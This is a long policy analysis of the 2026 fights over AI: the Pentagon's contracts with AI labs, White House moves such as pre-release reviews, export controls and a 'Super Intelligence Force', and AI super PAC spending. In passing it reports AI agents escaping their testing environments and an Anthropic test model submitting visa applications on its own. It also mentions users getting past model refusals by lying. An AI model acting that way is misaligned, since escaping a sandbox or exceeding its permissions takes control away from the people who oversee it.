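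Altman conceded that the agreement was "definitely rushed". On 2 March he wrote that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026). OpenAI published additional wording that forbids the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data, and said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Sources told Axios that nobody had formally signed the new language by 3 March (*Scoop*, 2026). A day later OpenAI's Connie LaRossa said the safeguards were "still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

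The amendment closes much of the gap on purchased data, though the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that the Pentagon calls incidental. It is also hard to reconcile with the control explanation. In a memo to staff, Dario Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". If he is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had just refused Anthropic. The public backlash may have made officials more flexible, or they may have thought OpenAI's qualified wording harmless. They may also have objected to Anthropic more than to the phrase, as Amodei believed. The negotiating drafts might show which explanation is right, but so far only Amodei's account is public.

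### The terms xAI and Google accepted

xAI was the first lab to accept "all lawful use" for classified work, and had signed an agreement by 23 February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Google followed on 27 April. It said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

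| Company | Response | Uses permitted | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Signed in February | "All lawful use" | None made public |
| OpenAI | Agreed on 27 February, then amended | "All lawful purposes" | No deliberate domestic surveillance; cloud only; OpenAI controls the safety systems |
| Google | Signed in April | "Any lawful government purpose" | Language against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight; no veto |
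| Anthropic | Refused on 26 February | Would have allowed lawful uses with two exceptions | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare |

The details of Google's contract are classified, and the limits in the table come from an anonymous source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called these limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

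Musk and Altman had said very different things about AI safety, but their companies accepted nearly the same phrase, which is the best evidence for the control explanation. That explanation also accounts for how OpenAI and Anthropic could claim the same red lines and end up on opposite sides, since OpenAI signed the phrase and Anthropic would not.

The control explanation does not account for Anthropic's refusal. Every lab faced the same demand, and refusing was expensive, so the reason must be particular to Anthropic. Amodei's long-held fears are the obvious candidate.

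The detailed contract terms are harder to interpret. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety systems, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its settings at the government's request. OpenAI may have cared more about the limits, but it also had more bargaining power. In late February the Pentagon urgently needed a substitute for Claude, and officials did not consider xAI's Grok a complete one. By late April the Pentagon had agreements with both xAI and OpenAI. In June it announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). Having more suppliers weakens each company's bargaining position.

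Optional projects probably show a company's convictions more clearly. xAI bid in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets. Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Two months later it still signed the classified agreement, which gave it no veto over how the military used Gemini.

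### Whose safeguards were real?

Amodei wrote his memo within hours of OpenAI's announcement, and The Information published it on 4 March. He called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and accused him of weakening public support for Anthropic to make it easier for the administration to punish the company. He thought OpenAI's technical safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model cannot determine whether a human will approve a strike or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans, and that users can get round its refusals by lying.

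OpenAI's executives had already made the opposite case. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said that Anthropic had reduced or removed its models' safeguards for classified work and relied mainly on usage policies. She said such policies alone were "not a guarantee of anything". Her colleague Boaz Barak thought Anthropic had unrealistic expectations of what a contract could do.

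Both sides made a valid criticism. A filter is easy to deceive, but Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it could not reliably tell whether the Pentagon obeyed its policy. OpenAI was also poorly placed to complain about missing safeguards, since, according to Axios, it had lifted its own usual safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, as had Google and xAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly identical stated limits, yet each dismissed the other's protections just as one replaced the other, as the rivalry explanation predicts. Amodei's memo fits that explanation less well, because he wrote it for Anthropic's staff, and calling OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch" would not have helped win customers. He apologised for the tone on 5 March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). The same day, Altman said it was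 "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

Amodei also claimed that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC. The donation may have made OpenAI more welcome, but OpenAI also accepted the phrase that Anthropic rejected, so the outcome doesn't show which mattered more.

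The bitterness did not drive the two companies' policies far apart. When Amodei proposed in September that the labs pace frontier development, Altman responded favourably.

### Competitors who defended Anthropic

Altman called the designation "a very bad decision" from the start. LaRossa said OpenAI was working to have it removed. OpenAI says it also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. A company interested only in taking Anthropic's business would probably have kept quiet.

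OpenAI risked little by defending Anthropic because it already had its own agreement, and it had reason to fear the precedent. Altman said he wanted to calm the conflict, which Kahn said raised the prospect of the government nationalising a lab or forcing one to supply technology on the government's terms. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, wrote to the Pentagon expressing concern about the designation.

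In a court brief dated 10 March, Microsoft (2026) asked Judge Rita Lin to suspend the designation under the older law for existing contracts. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but gave its contractors no such period. Microsoft acknowledged its own interest in the case, since it builds Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the military. GeekWire saw the brief as evidence of deepening ties between the two companies.

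Microsoft also endorsed two limits on military AI in its brief. It opposed mass surveillance of people inside the United States, and it opposed any use that might let "autonomous machines" begin a war on their own. The second limit is much weaker than Anthropic's, because a drone could choose and kill a target without starting a war. The brief is therefore better evidence of commercial interest than of shared belief. But here that interest led Microsoft to defend a company whose models compete with its own, which the rivalry explanation does not predict.

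### Employees against their employers

Many employees at Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic too, although they had little to gain from helping a competitor. An open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. A joint refusal would have made it much harder for the Pentagon to replace one lab with another.

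An open letter by Google and OpenAI employees in solidarity with Anthropic had more than 200 signatures when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) appeared on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported a separate statement in which workers called on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to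 reject the Pentagon's advances.

These actions support the belief explanation for individuals but weaken it for companies, because OpenAI and Google signed anyway. In 2018, protests by Google's employees helped end its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that close to 600 employees opposed the classified agreement in April 2026, but that management did not give way this time. The employees who signed the letters were a small minority of Google's workforce, so the letters do not show what most employees thought.

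### Investments and contracts between the camps

When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Amazon and Google together owned more than a quarter of it. Their stakes were worth over $300 billion at the offering price, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Both companies also sell AI that competes with Claude. Most of the ownership figures below come from Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

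| Company | How it competes with Anthropic | Commercial tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Sells its own AI models | Owned 14.7% at the public offering; could reach 23.8% by converting its remaining notes |
| Google | Sells Gemini | Owned 13.7%, including shares from a $10 billion purchase at the offering |
| Nvidia | Makes open models | Committed $10 billion to shares at the offering |
| Microsoft | Sells AI products, including some built on OpenAI's models | Bought shares at the offering; builds Claude into its own products |
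| SpaceX | Owns xAI, which makes Grok | Rents computing power to Anthropic |
| Palantir | Does not sell a frontier model | Carried Claude into the military's classified systems |

The investors stood to lose much more from serious damage to Anthropic than they could gain by taking over its Pentagon work. In an April filing, Amazon valued its stake at about $74 billion, according to Fortune (2026). A 1% fall would have cost it about $740 million on paper, more than three times the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's award. Google was in a similar position because it owned part of Anthropic and was also one of the companies replacing it.

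Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but the company depends on cloud providers in other ways. Sales through their marketplaces made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and it has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

In the days after the ban, Amodei spoke with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, while venture capital investors sought a settlement through contacts in the administration. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had "an ego and diplomacy problem". Anthropic's continued refusal to accept the clause favours the explanation that it acted on belief. By then, however, refusing had also become easier to justify commercially, because Claude had risen to the top of Apple's chart of free downloads and giving in would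 have alienated its new users.

Musk changed his mind about Anthropic within three months. In February 2026 he called it "evil" and wrote that it hated Western civilisation, according to *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026). In May SpaceX agreed to lease Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Musk said he had met Anthropic's leaders and that nobody had set off his "evil detector".

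Analysts gave less personal reasons for the deal in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). They said that Grok had too few users to fill the data centre, that SpaceX wanted the revenue before it sold shares to the public, and that Musk was suing OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus records payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two sites, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. One month's payment is more than six times the ceiling on xAI's 2025 Pentagon award.

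Musk's reversal is good evidence that ideological attacks can stop when business interests change, but it does not show that he attacked Anthropic to win military work. He was responding to Anthropic's announcement that investors had valued it at $380 billion, and xAI had got its classified agreement by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

Palantir's business interests conflicted with its politics. Peter Thiel chairs its board, but the company had built Claude into its Maven system, which the military went on to use in the Iran war despite Trump's order to drop Anthropic. According to Amodei's memo, Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a filter that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei thought Palantir wanted to placate unhappy employees, but it also had a business reason to make the offer, since it would have to rebuild its product if the negotiations failed. When they did fail,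 Palantir moved Maven to other models. It had so much Army business that it could hardly have kept Claude in a military system against the Pentagon's orders, whatever its leaders thought of Anthropic.

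## Who moved White House AI policy in 2025 and 2026?

The Trump administration changed direction on AI several times in 2025 and 2026. David Sacks and the Tech Right won many of the arguments behind these changes. But they lost a Senate vote 99 to 1, and in June 2026 the commerce secretary imposed the kind of government control they had long opposed. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions", and the decisions below support that claim. It is harder to establish whose opinions mattered, because Trump often already leaned towards the side that won.

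### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Sacks and much of the industry supported the ban. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied it to federal broadband grants, so that states would risk losing money if they regulated AI. Many Republican governors objected to losing their powers, and populists such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon objected to protecting technology companies. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted laws protecting children and musicians. She then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban.

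On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost. But Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three votes if every Democrat opposed them, so a handful of populists was enough to defeat the ban. Sacks's access to Trump was of limited use because the decision was up to senators, who had to answer to governors and voters.

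Supporters tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so Trump used it to pressure the states. He directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. He also directed Sacks and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to draft a federal law overriding state laws.

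The order's other main tool was litigation. In a memorandum, the attorney general created an AI Litigation Task Force "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with the president's policy. The task force was to argue mainly that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already override them.

Both arguments are difficult to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. Since Congress has passed no general AI statute, state AI laws have few federal rules to contradict. The order could still discourage state legislators, who might not want to spend years defending a law in court or risk their states' broadband grants.

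Sacks is the person most plausibly responsible for the order. He worked in the White House, he wanted preemption, and the order gave him a role in carrying it out. At Mar-a-Lago, Bannon had lobbied Trump against Sacks's policies, but he did not stop the order. The populists may have won one concession, since the order barred Sacks and Kratsios from proposing to override state laws on child safety, the issue on which Republican senators had been hardest to persuade.

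But Trump might have signed a similar order without Sacks. He had repealed Joe Biden's AI policies as soon as he returned to office, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "onerous regulations", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). After two failures in Congress, an order was also the only option left. Sacks probably influenced the order's timing and contents more than its direction.

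The order did not produce the federal law that the Tech Right wanted. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with Sacks on preemption, kept promoting it in Congress. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years. Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

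### The review of new models before release

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model gave the White House a reason to consider regulation of its own. The model could find software flaws, which could help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. In May the administration considered having the government examine frontier models before release. A draft order allowed 90 days for each review.

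By then Sacks had left his White House job, and several officials were competing to fill the gap. Most of the positions below come from Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) and Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

| Person | Role in mid-2026 | Position on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Outside adviser and co-chair of the science council | Opposed long reviews and new regulation |
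| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Wanted some oversight; worried about Mythos's effect on the financial system |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Took Bessent's concerns seriously and encouraged some oversight |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Imposed the controls on Anthropic's models |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Thought the Treasury had become too involved |
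| Emil Michael | Pentagon research chief | Wary of rules that could slow development or reduce competition |

Bessent had no formal responsibility for testing AI, but banks and other companies trusted him. Wiles, who sees the president constantly, was willing to listen to him, though she normally left AI policy to others.

Sacks and industry leaders told Trump that a three-month delay was too long in frontier AI and would help China catch up. Trump rejected the 90-day draft, saying it could stifle innovation. Sacks dropped his opposition once the limit fell to 30 days, according to press reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Trump signed the order in early June.

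Under the final order, developers could volunteer their models for up to 30 days of classified testing. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to set up the tests together. The order also created a clearinghouse through which AI developers and operators of essential services could find and repair software flaws.

Sacks's objection is the best explanation for the shorter review. Press accounts agree that he opposed the longer limit, the order stalled, the limit fell by two-thirds, and he then stopped objecting. He did not hold a full-time government job at the time. But other industry leaders made the same argument to Trump, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to Sacks rather than to them. Trump himself also disliked regulation and worried about China.

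A shortage of government staff is a less likely explanation. CISA had lost a third of its workforce under Trump and had no Senate-confirmed director, but an understaffed agency would normally ask for more time to test a model.

The result was a compromise, since the administration had shown little interest in examining models before Mythos. The Brennan Center pointed out that developers could apparently release a model before the tests were finished or despite the government's objections. But a company that did so would risk angering an administration that had already tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

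The reviews mattered more in practice than on paper. The order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, but by October it was managing the process, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all submitted leading models. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thought a bill requiring government approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration was already doing (*The strongest AI bills yet*). If they are right, Sacks shortened the review but could not stop it from becoming something close to a licence.

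### The controls on Fable

On 12 June 2026, days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick's department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was the public version of Mythos, with restrictions on its ability to find software flaws. The department used its power over exports, which also covers giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

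Anthropic took both models offline for everybody, so an order about foreigners became a general ban for several weeks. The company probably had little choice, because it sells access over the internet and cannot easily establish every user's nationality, and many of its own staff and its customers' staff are foreign.

A warning from Amazon led to the controls. Axios reported that the company took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. According to the Brennan Center, the apparent worry was that a loophole could let foreign adversaries get around Fable's restrictions.

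Amazon competes with Anthropic but was its largest investor, so it had more to lose than gain from damaging the company. Its warning was therefore probably sincere, though it may not have expected the government to respond so drastically.

The warning explains why the government acted, but not why it chose such a broad measure. The government had just created a testing process for this kind of problem but had not yet started it. The ban also covered citizens of friendly countries, whose banks and hospitals could have used the models to repair their systems.

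Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its fight with the Pentagon, but the administration's allies denied it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was openly contemptuous of the company, but Lutnick signed the letter, and Bessent, whom one of Axios's sources called "the more reasonable actor", received Amazon's warning. The government also let the models return within weeks, while the Pentagon kept trying to exclude Claude permanently. These facts make a real but badly handled security concern more likely than revenge. The feud may still have made officials less willing to give Anthropic time to fix the problem quietly.

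Competition between departments may also have contributed to the heavy response. Lutnick had reportedly fallen out of favour for straying from the administration's message in interviews and for not fully understanding his department's powers. The controls put him back at the centre of AI policy, and within days he was discussing access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit. Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had reacted too slowly to the new risks, while Cairncross thought Bessent was intruding. Such competition gives officials a reason to act quickly and visibly, though no public evidence shows that this was Lutnick's motive.

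Whatever the reason, the episode was a setback for the Tech Right. Axios described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could later extend to other labs. Sacks had spent the previous month resisting a slower, voluntary version. There is no public evidence that he asked for the controls, though they hurt a company he had often attacked. Krishnan was also about to leave the White House, and the Tech Right had less control over daily decisions there than a year earlier.

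### Coxon's resignation and Trump's "hoax"

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, publicly warned about the dangers of AI, and his warnings spread quickly through Washington. The Washington Examiner credits his resignation with starting a new push for AI legislation, and quotes Sacks suggesting that it was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The resignation helped people who wanted regulation, but that is not enough to show that someone planned it or its publicity.

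Congress reacted quickly. By 15 September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) presented this as unusual cooperation between the parties. On 16 September, Trahan and another House Democrat, Don Beyer, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately.

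Coxon may have triggered the reaction, but other people and events also contributed to it. During the same weeks, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all called for slower AI development. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Congressional elections were also approaching, and in a Politico poll that month, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity.

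Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" in a call to the All-In Summit on 14 September, days after the podcast's hosts had made much the same case. The same day, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president.

The podcast is better evidence of agreement between Trump and the investors than of who persuaded whom. Sacks and his friends may have influenced the president, but long before he knew them, Trump had dismissed many other inconvenient claims as hoaxes. He also had political reasons to defend AI. He had promoted data centres as a source of growth, and the calls for caution came partly from Anthropic, which was in court with his administration.

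### The "AI Force" becomes a task force

On 19 September 2026, Trump promised on social media to appoint a new AI czar and create an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, the military branch that Congress established in his first term. He wrote that the government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" AI and would deal with bad behaviour through the existing courts. According to Pantazi (2026), in *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"*, Trump gave no budget and did not say where in the government the force would be.

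The announcement surprised Trump's own advisers, so they can hardly have influenced the decision. Six months earlier, the White House had no plans to replace Sacks as czar. Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble* that officials and executives spent the weekend working out what the force might be and who could lead it. Curi's sources expected the new czar to be an experienced spokesman with Silicon Valley ties who could improve AI's reputation.

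Trump was trying to improve public opinion of AI. A New York Times-Siena poll released that week found that 61% of likely voters opposed building data centres for AI, including 47% of Republicans. Trump blamed "Radical Left Democrats" for attacking the technology. But there was opposition on the right too, where Humans First had planned rallies against data centres in five states for July, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026).

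On 29 September Trump invited the leaders of the AI companies to the White House and signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk signed a one-page safety accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign (Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties or timetable. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

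### Jay Clayton and his powers

On 4 October Trump chose a new czar from outside Silicon Valley, Jay Clayton. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He kept his job as director of national intelligence, which the Senate had confirmed him for in July 2026. As czar he chairs the AI Force, which Trump renamed the Super Intelligence Force.

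Conflict-of-interest law may have helped him, because most investors and executives with suitable experience owned shares in AI companies. People close to Sacks said he was unlikely to want the job again.

Clayton's appointment was only a small setback for the Tech Right. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and said no American should think a coordinated slowdown was a good strategy. His vice chairs on the Super Intelligence Force are Kupor and Michael, both from Silicon Valley, and Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission. Vance, Hegseth and Bessent are also members, and Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice advise the force from outside, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026).

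The force's charter also uses some of Sacks's language. Members are to plan for threats from AI while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", and Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier. Many conservatives use the term, however, so the wording does not prove that he wrote it.

Clayton has less power as czar than his title suggests. The Super Intelligence Force has no budget and no authority from Congress, and it reports to Trump and Wiles. It can coordinate agencies, gather information and make recommendations. Its members have much greater powers in their other jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, Bessent controls financial sanctions, and Ferguson can demand documents from companies. Ferguson had already opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. AI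 companies therefore have good reason to answer the force's letters, even if it cannot punish them for not replying.

The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day work period ending in mid-February 2027. It did not discuss new laws or rules. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the president's science council writes it, Sacks, Huang, Andreessen and Zuckerberg will assess risks created by companies they run or invest in, though they know the industry well.

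The force's early actions were still firmer than Trump's "hoax" remark would suggest. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael took charge of a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents. By early December the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

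Kupor defended this approach by arguing that fixed rules would soon be out of date. He and other officials think that outside audits and direct reports to company boards can work as well as government supervision, because they have legal consequences under securities law. If a company hides a bad audit from its shareholders, for example, the shareholders may be able to sue. Relying on securities law is a natural choice for a task force led by a former SEC chairman, but that law protects investors, and a model can endanger the public even if the company never misleads its shareholders. The approach is also weaker for private companies such as OpenAI, which have to disclose less than publicly traded ones.

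It is unclear who caused this turn towards audits and reporting. Bessent and Wiles had wanted some oversight since the spring and had regular access to Trump. The leaders of the largest labs were asking for outside scrutiny, so Trump lost little support in the industry by accepting audits. Voters were worried, and a midterm election was five weeks away when the companies signed the accord. Sacks's influence is easier to see in the administration's proposals, which included no new regulator and no binding rules.

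### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress were willing to go further. In July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin among its five cosponsors. It would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, partly to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

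By 4 December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals had appeared. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Backers | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Leaves the most open; sets no binding federal safety standards |
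| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm their models do, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. In 2025, Congress was debating whether to block state AI regulation with no federal system to replace it. Eighteen months later, the leading proposals would add federal rules and let states go further. This is a serious defeat for the Tech Right, and it also conflicts with the preemption in Anthropic's leaked draft.

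The change partly reflects the election, which gives Democrats the majority in January 2027. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Some companies may also prefer one federal regulator, even a strict one, to sudden bans like the one on Fable.

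Trump can veto any of these bills. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, and Maloy is the only Republican named as a backer of the three proposals. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto would push Congress towards lighter rules. The veto gives Sacks and other advisers another chance to influence the outcome, because they need to persuade only the president. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Even if Trump signed the SAFE AI Act soon afterwards, most of its measures would not take effect for another 18 months.

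## What did AI money buy in the 2026 elections?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most candidates they backed won their primaries. In November's close races, the results mostly followed party lines, and Republicans usually lost, regardless of which side of the AI dispute had paid for their advertisements. This makes it very hard to tell whether the money changed anything.

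### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to support the industry's allies and oppose its critics in both parties. Leading the Future's lead committee raises the money and sends most of its candidate spending through Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. A few months later, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. They also split their network by party.

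| Network | Committees | Main known donors |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big, American Mission, Building the Future; the nonprofit Build American AI | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each |
| Public First | Public First, Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values; the nonprofit Public First Action | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
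| Anti-industry groups | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions, Democratic donors |
| Innovation Council Action | Separate from Leading the Future | Reportedly Elon Musk and the Winklevoss twins, who are crypto investors |

Not all of Leading the Future's donors belong to the Tech Right. Transformer's *Think Big* page lists $500,000 from Ron Conway, the investor who endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024.

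Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million on the condition that the nonprofit not use it on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to the Jobs and Democracy super PAC. That $10 million could have come from other donors, but outsiders cannot check because the nonprofit does not have to name them. The condition also has limited practical effect, since a gift that pays for a group's other work lets it spend more of its remaining money on elections.

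Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly attack candidates instead of supporting them. Innovation Council Action, which David Sacks endorsed, pledged to spend about $100 million to support deregulation, according to The Next Web (2026). The pledge doesn't show how much the group spent, and Stan's account of the November results attributes the AI money to the Leading the Future and Public First networks.

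Few voters would have learned about AI policy from the advertisements. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while the same network praised the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) also found advertisements that did not mention AI, from committees whose names did not suggest a link to the industry. Avoiding the subject is a sensible way to spend money on behalf of an unpopular industry, but it means that a win for one of these candidates does not show that voters support the donors' policies.

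Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. So the super PAC's filings may not show who ultimately received the money. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### Why the totals differ

Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) showed only $75.5 million by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The other $65 million or so could be donations to Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors, or unpaid pledges. Public records do not show how much came from each.

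Sources also disagree on how much Leading the Future's network spent. Gage uses Transformer's figure of $27.9 million as of 6 November, compared with $44.4 million for Public First, its allies and the anti-industry groups. Citation Needed, a newsletter by Molly White, who runs a separate tracker, records $37.6 million for the network.

The higher figure is more likely to be right. By 1 December, Transformer's own pages showed $18.8 million from Think Big and $2.5 million from Building the Future, a committee that supports data centres and began advertising in mid-October. Citation Needed's *Networks* page had recorded $9.3 million in support of Republicans by July. These total $30.6 million, excluding anything American Mission spent after July.

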